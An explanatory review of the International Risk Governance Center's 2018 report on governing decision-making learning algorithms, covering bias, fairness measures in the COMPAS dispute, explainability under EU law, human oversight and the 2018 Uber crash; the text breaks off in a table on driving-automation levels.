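# The International Risk Governance Center's 2018 report on governing decision-making algorithms

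## The workshop, the report and the organisation behind them

A decision-making algorithm is a computer procedure that makes a decision or guides the people who make it, for instance on whether to pay an insurance claim, grant a loan or apply a car's brakes. On 9 and 10 July 2018 the International Risk Governance Center (IRGC), part of the Swiss university EPFL in Lausanne, gathered specialists near Zurich to discuss how societies should govern such algorithms. IRGC's *The Governance of Decision-Making Algorithms* (2018) followed in November. It runs to 28 pages with references and is meant for policymakers, businesses and researchers who already work with these algorithms or are thinking about it. Governance here covers laws and regulators as well as industry standards, ethics boards, company rules and professional conventions.

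### IRGC and risk governance

Morgan, Florin and colleagues (2025), in *The International Risk Governance Council*, trace the organisation to informal talks among business, government and academic leaders at the Engelberg Forum in Switzerland at the start of the century. The talks led to the International Risk Governance Council, a non-profit foundation set up in Geneva in 2003 with the Swiss government's help. Its early funding came from Swiss federal agencies and from companies such as the reinsurer Swiss Re and the utility Électricité de France. In 2012, after a government review had proposed an academic host, the secretariat moved to EPFL, which then provided most of the funding. According to IRGC's *Annual Report 2018*, from 2016 the name IRGC covered both the original foundation and the centre at EPFL that published the report on algorithms.

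Morgan and colleagues write as insiders. Granger Morgan chaired the council's scientific committee, Marie-Valentine Florin ran the organisation, and their co-authors Igor Linkov and Jonathan Wiener attended the 2018 workshop. Their ties to IRGC matter more for any judgement of what it achieved than for dates and funders, where they matter little.

By 2018 IRGC had published on nanotechnology, carbon capture, synthetic biology and shale gas, and more recently on cyber security, driverless cars and precision medicine (treatment tailored to a patient's genes and lifestyle). IRGC picked such subjects partly because weak governance was holding back a promising technology. This helps explain the tone of the report on algorithms. IRGC wants societies to be able to use algorithms, and treats governance partly as a means to that end.

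Risk governance is how governments, firms, experts and the public together identify, assess, manage and communicate a risk. IRGC's founders preferred the term to "risk management" because they judged that nobody could simply manage or control many of the risks that concerned them. A factory owner can manage the risk that a boiler will burst, but nobody has that kind of control over an algorithm that one company builds, another trains on its customers' records and a public office then buys.

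IRGC has its own method for such cases, the Risk Governance Framework. Ortwin Renn of the University of Stuttgart led its development, and IRGC first described it in a 2005 white paper. As Morgan and colleagues explain, the framework rests on a broad analysis of approaches to three activities: assessment, which establishes how likely and how severe a harm is; management, which means choosing measures and carrying them out; and communication between those who decide on a risk and those who bear it. Policymakers, regulators and risk managers can adapt it to any major risk.

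IRGC did not apply this procedure to learning algorithms, and the 2018 report does not even mention the framework. The report neither estimates how likely the various harms are nor ranks them. It is closer to a survey of the issues that a proper assessment would have to settle.

### Two days in Rüschlikon

The workshop took place in Rüschlikon, on Lake Zurich, at the conference centre of the Swiss Re Institute, Swiss Re's research arm. The institute helped pay for the workshop and the wider project. EPFL's Center for Digital Trust helped prepare and run the meeting.

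IRGC had drawn up six blocks of questions, which served as the agenda:

- The need for governance: what good the algorithms do, and where present arrangements fall short.
- Bias, human rights and fairness, including whether algorithms could correct human prejudice as well as repeat it.
- Reliability and accountability: which failures are likeliest and most worrying, and what degree of explanation is technically feasible, legally possible and socially desirable.
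- Data protection and liability: whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that had taken effect some six weeks earlier, applies to such algorithms, and who is responsible when something goes wrong.
- Trust: whether anyone can mandate trustworthiness, and whether new oversight bodies are necessary.
- Priorities for technical design and for governance.

IRGC gives the number of participants as 30 but thanks 34 people by name for attending. The lower figure probably leaves out the hosts, since the 34 include three IRGC staff and Gilles Dubochet of the Center for Digital Trust.

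Nine of the 34 worked for insurers: five for Swiss Re, three for Zurich Insurance and one for the Swiss health insurer Helsana. Eight came from EPFL, including the organisers, and five from Zurich's two universities. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that was then scoping principles for AI, sent three people. The remaining nine included staff of the data-analysis company Palantir, the bank HSBC, the Canadian start-up Element AI and the World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group.

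Insurers have two interests in the subject. They use algorithms to price contracts and detect fraud, and they pay when a machine causes an accident. Insurance contracts come first in IRGC's table of risks and benefits, and in a passage on driverless cars IRGC warns that regulators may be tempted by a "shortcut" that puts legal responsibility mainly on insurers. Swiss Re would probably agree with that warning. None of this is evidence that the sponsor steered the text, but readers should know who took part. Nobody on the list gives a court, a police force, a hospital or a national regulator as an employer, although many of the report's examples come from criminal justice and medicine.

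Kujtesë Bejtullahu Michalopoulos of IRGC wrote the report, and Florin and Dubochet contributed to it and edited it. Other participants and outside experts, including Morgan and two people from Swiss Re, commented on the text. IRGC says the report was "inspired by" the workshop and that its views and recommendations do not necessarily represent those of individual participants or their employers. The participants did not vote or agree on a statement, so when the text attributes an insight to "participants", it is safest to read this as the organisers' account of the discussion.

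### Learned behaviour instead of programmed rules

The workshop dealt with decision-making algorithms in general, but IRGC narrowed its report to what it calls decision-making learning algorithms (DMLAs). It defines a DMLA as an information system that uses data and advanced computing techniques, including machine learning, to recommend a course of action to people, issue commands to automated systems, or both. For example, the software in a modern car may give the driver information about the road, prompt the driver to brake before an obstacle, or apply the brakes itself.

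Taken literally, the definition is too wide. Because it uses the word "including", a system need not learn anything to meet it, and a fixed statistical formula that recommends which insurance claims to check for fraud might qualify. IRGC excludes such formulas by distinguishing DMLAs from traditional algorithms, which engineers specify in advance. How a DMLA operates depends on both the data it receives and the method by which it learns.

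For example, a bank can program its software to refuse every applicant whose debts exceed a set share of income. Somebody chose that rule, and it can be read in the code. Or the bank can give the software records of past loans and a method for finding patterns in them, and let it derive a rule for telling good borrowers from bad. Different records would then produce a different rule, even with the same code.

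IRGC quotes the journalist Andrew Smith's overstated claim that once an algorithm is learning, nobody knows its rules and parameters with any certainty. Developers can print out every parameter of a trained system, though they often cannot tell from the parameters how it will treat a new case. Many systems also stop learning before they go on sale. IRGC itself distinguishes algorithms that developers test and release in versions from those that learn more or less continuously, which are harder to test and audit.

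IRGC describes several types of machine learning in a footnote. In supervised learning, developers give the system examples with the right answers, such as scans with a doctor's diagnosis attached, and train it until it predicts the answers accurately enough. In unsupervised learning, the system searches data without given answers for patterns, including previously unknown ones. In reinforcement learning, the system learns repeatedly from its past experience and its environment to reach the best outcome it can. Semi-supervised learning lies between the supervised and unsupervised types.

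IRGC reported in 2018 that, apart from technology giants, certain governments and some innovative firms, organisations were still exploring what was possible with DMLAs, if they were considering them at all. It gave no figure. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) puts the share of EU businesses that used AI in 2025 at 20%. The share ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). In Germany, the share among firms with at least ten employees rose from 26% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, according to the federal statistics office's *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). These figures cover AI of every sort, including tools that only draft or translate text, and they leave out public bodies, so they don't show how many organisations let a learning system make or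 guide their decisions.

### Benefits, risks and what the risks depend on

IRGC credits DMLAs with six benefits. They can analyse more data, from more sources, than people can. They produce results faster and at lower cost. They scale, finding links and patterns across large fields or several fields at once. They process information more consistently than people, and they adapt quickly to changing data, sometimes in real time. They are also convenient, because they take over tedious work and free people for other things.

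Against these IRGC sets eight risks:

- Wrong or inaccurate results, which are hard to detect or correct because the origin of a decision is obscure and the systems are difficult to test.
- Faulty software, since nobody yet knows enough to write programs that are always correct.
- Threats to privacy and data protection, which conflict with the algorithms' need for fuller data.
- Discrimination and unfairness, above all where algorithms reproduce existing biases about race, gender, age or income.
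- Loss of accountability, when the system is a "black box" and nobody can explain a decision or answer for it.
- Loss of human oversight in fields where human judgement matters, such as medicine and criminal justice.
- Excessive surveillance and social control by governments or businesses.
- Manipulation and malicious use, for instance in crime, in democratic politics or in indiscriminate warfare.

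Some entries in the two lists describe the same property. An algorithm that treats every case consistently also repeats its mistakes consistently, and one that adapts in real time is harder to test than one that stays fixed. IRGC partly makes this point in a table that pairs a risk with a benefit in each field. Better actuarial analysis may spread insurance risk more efficiently, but incorrect analysis may misprice it or bring unfair discrimination into premiums. Face recognition may reduce mistaken identification by eyewitnesses, a leading cause of wrongful convictions, but it may also be used for illegal surveillance. The table doesn't estimate the size of any risk or benefit, so readers cannot use it to judge which is greater in a given case.

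IRGC concedes that each of these risks can also arise when humans decide. A fair comparison therefore requires knowing how well hospitals, courts and insurers decide now, and decisions inside complex institutions are not easy to study.

The list is also incomplete. In a footnote, IRGC reproduces a different classification by the communication researchers Florian Saurwein, Natascha Just and Michael Latzer, the last of whom took part in the workshop. It includes abuse of market power, violations of intellectual property, effects on people's cognitive capacities, and a narrowing of the information that people encounter. IRGC does not explain why these are missing from its own list of eight, although it later briefly discusses the narrowing of information and the dominance of a few companies.

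To help regulators work out where harms may arise, IRGC identifies four things that affect the risk: the method by which the algorithm reaches decisions, the degree of human control, the field of use, and the purpose and people behind the system. For a program that diagnoses illness from scans, the risk depends on whose scans it learned from and under what guidance. It also depends on whether a doctor makes the final decision, supervises and can step in, or has no way to take back control. The field matters because medicine has its own tests and standards of proof, which a hospital can use to judge the program, while an unregulated field may have none. Purpose matters too, because a hospital could use the program to treat patients earlier, while an insurer could use the same program to avoid expensive customers, with very different results for the patients.

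IRGC gives the four unequal space, with about six pages on method and less than one on the field of use. Much of that page consists of questions, such as whether DMLAs in aviation should be as reliable as current avionics. This is odd, because IRGC reports that the participants repeatedly said the field matters. A hospital or an insurance supervisor looking for a standard to apply would find the right question in the report but would have to work out the answer alone.

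## How learning algorithms reach wrong or unfair decisions

Software that derives its rule from past records depends heavily on what those records contain. IRGC therefore starts with data, then turns to the learning process and to how people read the output, and finds that error and bias can enter at each stage. As an example of how clever code does not make up for missing data, IRGC cites IBM's Watson Health, a medical system that had not achieved much by 2017, partly because suitable training data were scarce or hard to get.

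A large dataset can also cover the wrong cases. A driving system trained mainly in one kind of place, or on drivers who are too similar, may fail in other conditions. It also has to cope with common human mistakes, such as ignoring a stop sign, and it can only learn to do so if its training data include them.

### Correct records, wrong lesson

IRGC describes a model that learned to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It predicted that patients with asthma were more likely to survive, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. Using the model to guide treatment would be dangerous, because a hospital that sent low-risk patients home would send home some of those who most needed care.

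IRGC uses the case to show that a model may be unable to explain its findings, but the error starts in the data. The records may all be correct and representative of the hospital's patients. However, they show how asthma patients fare with intensive treatment, and a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know how they would fare without it. More records of the same sort would only reinforce the error. IRGC's general advice to improve the quality and representativeness of data would therefore not have helped, though someone who knew how the hospital treated asthma patients might have prevented the error.

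### Outcomes that nobody observes

In other cases, part of the data does not exist. American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the law requires them to base this decision on what they predict the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) point out that researchers can observe new crimes only by defendants whom judges released, so they don't know what the jailed defendants would have done.

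Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome from which an algorithm learns. *The Selective Labels Problem* explains that the problem affects testing because the released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants. The problem also affects training, which *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) examines.

In an invented example, 100 defendants have identical files. Judges meet them and release the 20 who seem steadiest, and two of these commit a new crime. An algorithm that has only the files and those 20 outcomes will estimate a 10% risk for everyone with such a file. The other 80 may be much more dangerous, but nobody can detect the mistake from the records until a court releases them.

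Kleinberg and colleagues partly get round the problem of not knowing what jailed defendants would have done if released, because courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Lenient and strict judges therefore see similar defendants, so the people whom only lenient judges release give some idea of how the additional people jailed by strict judges would have acted. The method does not work for defendants whom every judge would jail.

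IRGC covers all this in two sentences and a footnote, although the problem extends well beyond bail decisions. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans, and an insurer seldom learns whether the claims it paid without checking were fraudulent.

### Systems that keep learning after release

IRGC compares testing each new version before its release to licensing. Such a test is informative because the version in use is the one that passed. But a system that goes on learning may pass a test in January and apply a different rule by June, so the testers would have to repeat their work after every change or limit in advance what could change. IRGC adds that the difficulty is greatest when one organisation both develops and uses the system. There is then no sale at which a customer could ask for test results.

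Continued learning can also worsen the problem of missing outcomes. For example, a system that picks insurance claims for investigators to check, and learns from what they find, receives new evidence only about the claims it picked. If it wrongly treats one type of claim as safe, investigators stop checking that type and don't find the fraud that would correct the error.

Algorithms may also go wrong together. IRGC gives the example of oil traders whose systems all learn from the same data and so might buy or sell at once. It suggests that regulators may have to specify how to determine the accuracy of learning algorithms, but does not propose a method.

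### Rare targets and false alarms

A system that looks for something rare can be wrong about most of the people it flags, even if its error rate is tiny. IRGC illustrates this with SKYNET, a system proposed to the US National Security Agency for finding terrorist couriers from smartphone data. Its false-positive rate, the share of innocent people it wrongly flags, was 0.008%. Among 55 million people, that means about 4,400 false suspects.

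IRGC took these figures from Zweig, Wenzelburger and Krafft (2018), in *On Chances and Risks of Security Related Algorithmic Decision Making Systems*, and reproduced them correctly. Zweig and colleagues worked from slides that Edward Snowden had leaked, and they report several further facts that make the system look worse:

- The designers set the threshold for suspicion so that the system would catch only half of the couriers they already knew about.
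- An earlier version had a false-positive rate of 0.18%, or about 99,000 people.
- That version had only "a handful" of known couriers to learn from. The designers reached the lower rate after adding people who were merely under suspicion to the examples.

The last point matters because the system then partly learned to find people who resembled existing suspects, whether or not those suspects were guilty.

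Zweig and colleagues note that the number of real couriers is unknown, so it is hard to say whether 4,400 false suspects is a reasonable number. If there were 100 couriers, for example, the system would flag 50 of them along with 4,400 innocent people, so only about 1.1% of those flagged (50 of 4,450) would be couriers. With the earlier version, the figure would be about 0.05%.

The cause is the low base rate, the share of the population that has the property in question. A low base rate also makes overall accuracy almost meaningless. In the invented case, SKYNET would be right about 99.99% of people, but a system that never flagged anyone would be more accurate, since it would be wrong only about the 100 couriers. A figure of 1.1% might be good enough for deciding whose file an analyst should read, but hardly for deciding whom to arrest.

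IRGC warns that a system may be accurate for one group of people and not for another, and writes that this is already evident in facial recognition. It cites a 2018 article by the technology site CNET, whose headline describes the software as inaccurate in 98% of cases. That figure is the share of alerts from a London Metropolitan Police system that picked out the wrong person. Base rates help explain it. Very few passers-by are on a police watch list, so even a low false-positive rate will produce mostly false alerts.

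But the 98% figure covers everyone together, so it cannot show whether the software errs more often on some groups than on others. Supporting IRGC's claim requires separate error rates for each group. *Gender Shades*, a paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in early 2018, was a better source. It found that commercial software for telling men from women in photographs was much less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men.

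### Proxies and the data needed to find them

An algorithm can treat groups differently without data on who belongs to which group. It only needs a proxy, which is information that stands in for the missing attribute, as a postcode may stand in for race or income. IRGC's example is the office-supplies chain Staples, which offered lower online prices to customers who lived near a competitor's shop. Customers on low incomes tended to live further away and so paid more.

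A company can set such prices with a fixed rule and no machine learning. Learning makes the problem harder to notice, because the software may find a proxy that nobody chose. The victims may not notice either. For example, people who never see a job advertisement do not know that an algorithm showed it to others.

Deleting the sensitive attribute does not help if proxies remain, and deleting the proxies also discards useful information. A home insurer that stops using postcodes removes a proxy for race, but also loses information about floods and burglaries.

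Suppose a bank deletes ethnicity from its loan records to be fair. If its software then refuses one ethnic group more often based on postcodes, the bank cannot find out, because it can no longer compare refusal rates between groups. To check for the bias, it needs the information it wanted to exclude. IRGC calls this an "almost paradoxical situation" and asks whether it is socially acceptable and whether the law would have to change, but answers neither question.

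The EU has since answered the legal one. Its privacy law, the GDPR, forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion and health, with limited exceptions. (Age and sex are not among these categories, so the paradox is less of a legal problem for them.) Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act gave providers of high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, a legal basis for processing special categories where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

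The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) deleted Article 10(5) and put a broader Article 4a in its place. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. Article 4a keeps the old permission for providers of high-risk systems and extends it to the organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The bank can now run the check itself, even if it bought its software from someone else. Six conditions apply:

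- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the data have up-to-date security and privacy protection, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
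- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have served.

In its reasons for the change, the European Union calls bias detection a substantial public interest and mentions tools that score applications for public permits. The extended permission does not require anyone to test for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have a duty to look for it, but the Omnibus postponed that duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the AI Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even with permission, a bank that never asked its customers about their ethnicity has no ethnicity data to check its decisions against. The ban on access by other parties may also hinder independent auditors.

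### COMPAS and two measures of fairness

Even with access to the sensitive data, people can disagree about what a fair result would be. The best-known dispute over this concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. According to *Psychological AI*, an article on algorithm design, American courts have consulted it for more than a million defendants, and it uses more than 130 variables that its maker does not disclose.

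In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as higher risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, replied that the scores meant the same for everyone, because Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. ProPublica was comparing false-positive rates, while Northpointe was comparing how often a high score proved correct.

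Both can be right. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 50% of group A and 30% of group B will reoffend. In each group, the program flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged wrongly | 200 | 120 |
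| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 120 ÷ 700 = 17% |

A flag means the same in both groups, as Northpointe would want. Yet a harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B, which was ProPublica's complaint. The false-positive rate is the product of three numbers:

false-positive rate = share of reoffenders flagged × (wrong flags ÷ correct flags) × (reoffenders ÷ non-reoffenders)

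The first two are equal in both groups. The third is 1 in group A and about 0.43 in group B, so the false-positive rates must differ. If the developers reduced the rate in group A to 17% as well, while still catching 60% of reoffenders, 78% of flags would be correct in group A and only 60% in group B, and the program would fail Northpointe's test. When base rates differ, a program that catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups can satisfy both measures only if it never flags anyone wrongly.

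Arithmetic cannot determine which measure should prevail. Judges need a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, while defendants who would not have reoffended care about their chance of being flagged anyway. Zweig and colleagues point out that nobody has settled on the proper measure of racial bias, and argue that a democratic process should decide. The base rates are also open to question, because courts record arrests and convictions, not every crime. If the police watch one group more closely, its recorded rate of reoffending will be too high.

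IRGC mentions none of this in its main text. It writes that, according to ProPublica, such software can perpetuate racial biases, and puts the "reactions" in a footnote. One of the two articles in that footnote, by Sam Corbett-Davies and three colleagues, appeared under a headline calling the alleged bias "not that clear". The other is a later ProPublica piece headlined "Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say". The conflict between the measures was therefore in IRGC's own sources. Someone who reads only the main text will probably conclude that better data could remove the bias, but part of the dispute is about what should count as bias.

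### Benchmarks and fallible humans

A bail algorithm that makes many mistakes may still be an improvement if judges make more. IRGC therefore wants each field to state the benchmarks for judging an algorithm's performance, and to take account of the errors and biases of human decision-makers.

The report raises questions about benchmarks in four fields but sets none itself. In medicine, the questions are whether the standard should be the "truly positive case" (a patient who really has the disease) and whether an algorithm must at least match current diagnosis before anyone authorises it. In transport, the question is whether the ability to fail safely matters most; in criminal justice, whether an algorithm can respect due process; and in public policy, whether neutrality between groups is the right norm. Due process and neutrality are principles, and turning either into a benchmark would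 require choosing a measure, a minimum score and a human comparison. The COMPAS dispute shows how much can depend on the choice of measure.

Bail decisions show that algorithms can be usefully compared with human judges. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated an algorithm making release decisions in place of judges. If it jailed as many people as the judges did, crime by released defendants would fall by up to 24.8%. If it allowed as much crime as the judges did, the jail population would fall by up to 42%. These gains were possible while also reducing the percentage of Black and Hispanic people in jail. The study is close to a benchmark because it holds either the jailing rate or crime fixed and compares the algorithm with judges on the other. It is still a simulation, and judges may have aims that it does not capture. IRGC cites the study only for the difficulty of making the comparison and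 omits the result, which is some of the best evidence on the question IRGC raises.

The result also depends on how researchers test the humans. *Psychological AI* states that COMPAS predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment behind such claims and found that, under similar conditions, people again did about as well as algorithms. But algorithms predicted better than people on three other datasets, especially when participants were not told after each answer whether they were right. Judges rarely get such prompt feedback, so the tests without it are probably closer to a courtroom, although the participants were not judges.

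Counting errors is also not enough to judge an algorithm. IRGC warns that algorithms may make fewer mistakes than people overall but worse ones by human standards. A self-driving car might crash less often than human drivers and still hit a pedestrian whom any driver would have seen. IRGC hypothesizes, without giving evidence, that the public will forgive a person more readily than a machine and may reject a useful technology at its first failure.

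In many courts and hospitals the algorithm only advises, so the useful comparison is between decisions made with its advice and decisions made without it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about imaginary defendants, some with a risk estimate and some without. The estimate lowered the probability of prison for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4% and raised it for relatively poor ones from 45.8% to 61.2%. The checklist also describes a program meant to help pathologists tell liver cancers apart. The pathologists became more accurate when the program was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

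## Explanation, human control and liability

When an algorithm contributes to a wrong decision, the person harmed needs to know what went wrong and who is accountable. IRGC links accountability to transparency, due process, fairness and legal responsibility, but most closely to explainability, the degree to which one can explain how a decision was made. Without such an explanation, nobody can show that a particular party made a mistake, so opacity encourages deniability "almost by default".

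A German case shows how this happens. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions. But those clients generally do not have the information needed to explain a score.

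### Explaining a refused loan

IRGC distinguishes several kinds of explanation, which an invented bank can illustrate. The bank gives every applicant 90 points, adds 2 for each year in the current job, subtracts 1 for each percent of income spent on debts, and subtracts 10 for certain postcodes. Applicants need 60 points. A woman has been in her job for five years, spends 40% of her income on debts and lives in one of those postcodes. She gets 90 + 10 − 40 − 10 = 50 points, so the bank refuses her.

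- A global explanation describes how the system weighs factors in general. Here it is the formula.
- A local explanation covers one decision: her debts cost her 40 points and her postcode 10, while her job earned her 10.
- A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have altered the result. If her debts had taken 30% of her income, she would have reached 60.

The bank could also truthfully tell her that five more years in the job, or a different postcode, would have been enough. If it would rather not discuss postcodes, it can mention only her debts. The letter would be correct, but she would not learn that she would have got the loan with a different postcode.

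Workshop participants warned of "conveniently plausible" explanations. The danger is greater with a learned model, which may have no readable formula. Developers often explain a simpler model built to imitate it, but the two models may give different results for the applicant who complains. Participants also noted that explanations help people who want to attack a system. For example, a fraudster who learns why an insurer stopped one claim knows what to change in the next.

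IRGC does not demand that everything be fully explained, and it concedes that people rarely explain their own decisions completely or accurately. Where explainability conflicts with performance, it proposes that explanation becomes less necessary over time if a system performs well and has a lasting positive effect on people's lives. If the outcomes are negative and significant, IRGC considers it worth giving up some performance to get an explanation.

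This rule does not work for an ordinary loan model. Suppose the model approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and refuses 300. The outcome is good for most of the 700 and bad for most of the 300. The bank must choose between a readable and an opaque model before it knows who will get a loan, so it cannot use the opaque one only for approvals. Some approvals are also harmful, because the borrowers cannot repay.

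A bank could follow a narrower version of the rule by giving reasons only to people it refuses, but choosing a model that would let it give reasons to anyone. IRGC also suggests separating high-stakes from low-stakes decisions, which is more practical because a bank knows in advance that a mortgage matters more than an advertisement. The conflict may also be rarer than the rule implies. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for structured data such as credit histories and criminal records, readable models often predict about as well as opaque ones.

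### The right to an explanation in EU law

Article 22 of the GDPR forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect that person in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

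Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

IRGC thought the exceptions left it unclear when the ban would apply, partly because member states might interpret them differently. It also wrote that a right to explanation "appears in Article 13", but that article requires "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" comes from recital 71, part of the law's preamble, which is not binding by itself.

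IRGC reported that there was no consensus on what this meant. The scholars Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that people could demand only a general description of a system, not the reasons for a particular decision. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé argued the same year that the articles, read together, gave people a right to information they could understand.

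The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has since settled much of this in OQ's case. It ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that under any narrower reading, the rules would not cover the agency and the lender could not supply the information. The German court had found that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore illegal unless an exception applied, and the German court had to decide whether a national law on scoring provided one.

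In 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated check by the credit-assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. A counterfactual explanation may be suitable, but handing over an algorithm alone is not enough. If the firm invokes trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests of both sides.

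Firms must describe what they "actually applied", so manufactured explanations are legally risky. A letter that mentioned the woman's debts and concealed her postcode would probably break this requirement, but she would have to suspect the omission before she could challenge it.

Article 22 does not cover decisions in which a human plays a real part. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, even if an employee makes the final decision. People who believe such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision.

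It is less clear when people can use this right. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, the delay to December 2027 covers "certain obligations" for the listed high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties for such systems, so it seems to apply already. But a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until the rules that define such systems take effect.

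Article 22 has not changed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening it as part of a wider revision of the GDPR. The first compromise draft by EU governments appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but none of the revision is law yet (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The European Parliament is likely to settle its position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*).

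Cornelißen writes that the governments' position would also make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive requests for personal data. This part may matter more for explanations, since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling rests on the right of access to that data. Turki (2026) notes in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that Uber drivers have also used access requests to defend their rights at work.

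### Humans in, on and off the loop

Human control may prevent damage, while an explanation usually comes after it. IRGC compares learning algorithms with automatic lifts, which the public distrusted when they replaced human operators. An emergency stop button, an emergency telephone and a calming voice helped to win people over. The button is useful because a stopped lift is usually safe and its passengers have time to think, neither of which is true of a car in traffic.

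IRGC describes three degrees of control:

- In the loop: the algorithm stops at some stage and hands the decision to a human, who tells it how to proceed.
- On the loop: the algorithm informs a human supervisor, who can change the decision or take over.
- Off the loop: nobody can take control, either because the designers provided for no supervision or because the decision is irreversible, like a missile launch.

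IRGC warns that a human placed "on the loop" to supervise an algorithm often cannot do so effectively in practice. A trading algorithm can order trades worth millions in a fraction of a second. Slower systems can overwhelm people too. Someone who supervises 2,000 loan decisions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. Supervisors may also lack the practice, attention or background knowledge to take over when a difficult case arrives.

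IRGC describes humans in the loop as fully in control, but they may just accept what the algorithm recommends. Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). In their experiment, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants put their company's interests above fairness. The experiment does not show how well people notice other kinds of error, but it is a reason to doubt that an employee's approval protects a loan applicant.

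### The Uber crash and the levels of driving automation

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. IRGC's account draws on the preliminary findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The software classified the woman as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. It did not determine that the car needed to brake hard until 1.3 seconds before impact. Uber said it had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to avoid erratic driving. It relied on the human operator to step in, but had not designed the system to alert her.

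The NTSB's final report, from November 2019, corrects and extends this account. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, which made her path harder to predict. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back any braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to prevent reactions to false alarms. The system sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact.

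The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, including poor supervision of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. The pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed. IRGC had presented the crash as a sign of how difficult machine learning for driving is, but the NTSB's final report puts more weight on choices by Uber's engineers and managers, which better training data would not have corrected.

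IRGC concludes from the case that Levels 2 and 3 of driving automation are the hardest to put into practice. The levels come from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The conclusion is reasonable, because both levels depend on a driver who has little to do most of the time. But IRGC groups the levels wrongly:

| SAE level | IRGC's grouping | Who must act if the system fails, according to SAE |
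|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Human in control | The driver, who must watch the road throughout |
| 3 | Human can and must take control if need be | The driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | Human can and must take control if need be | The system, within the conditions it was built for |
| 5 | Human cannot take control back | The system, wherever a human could drive |

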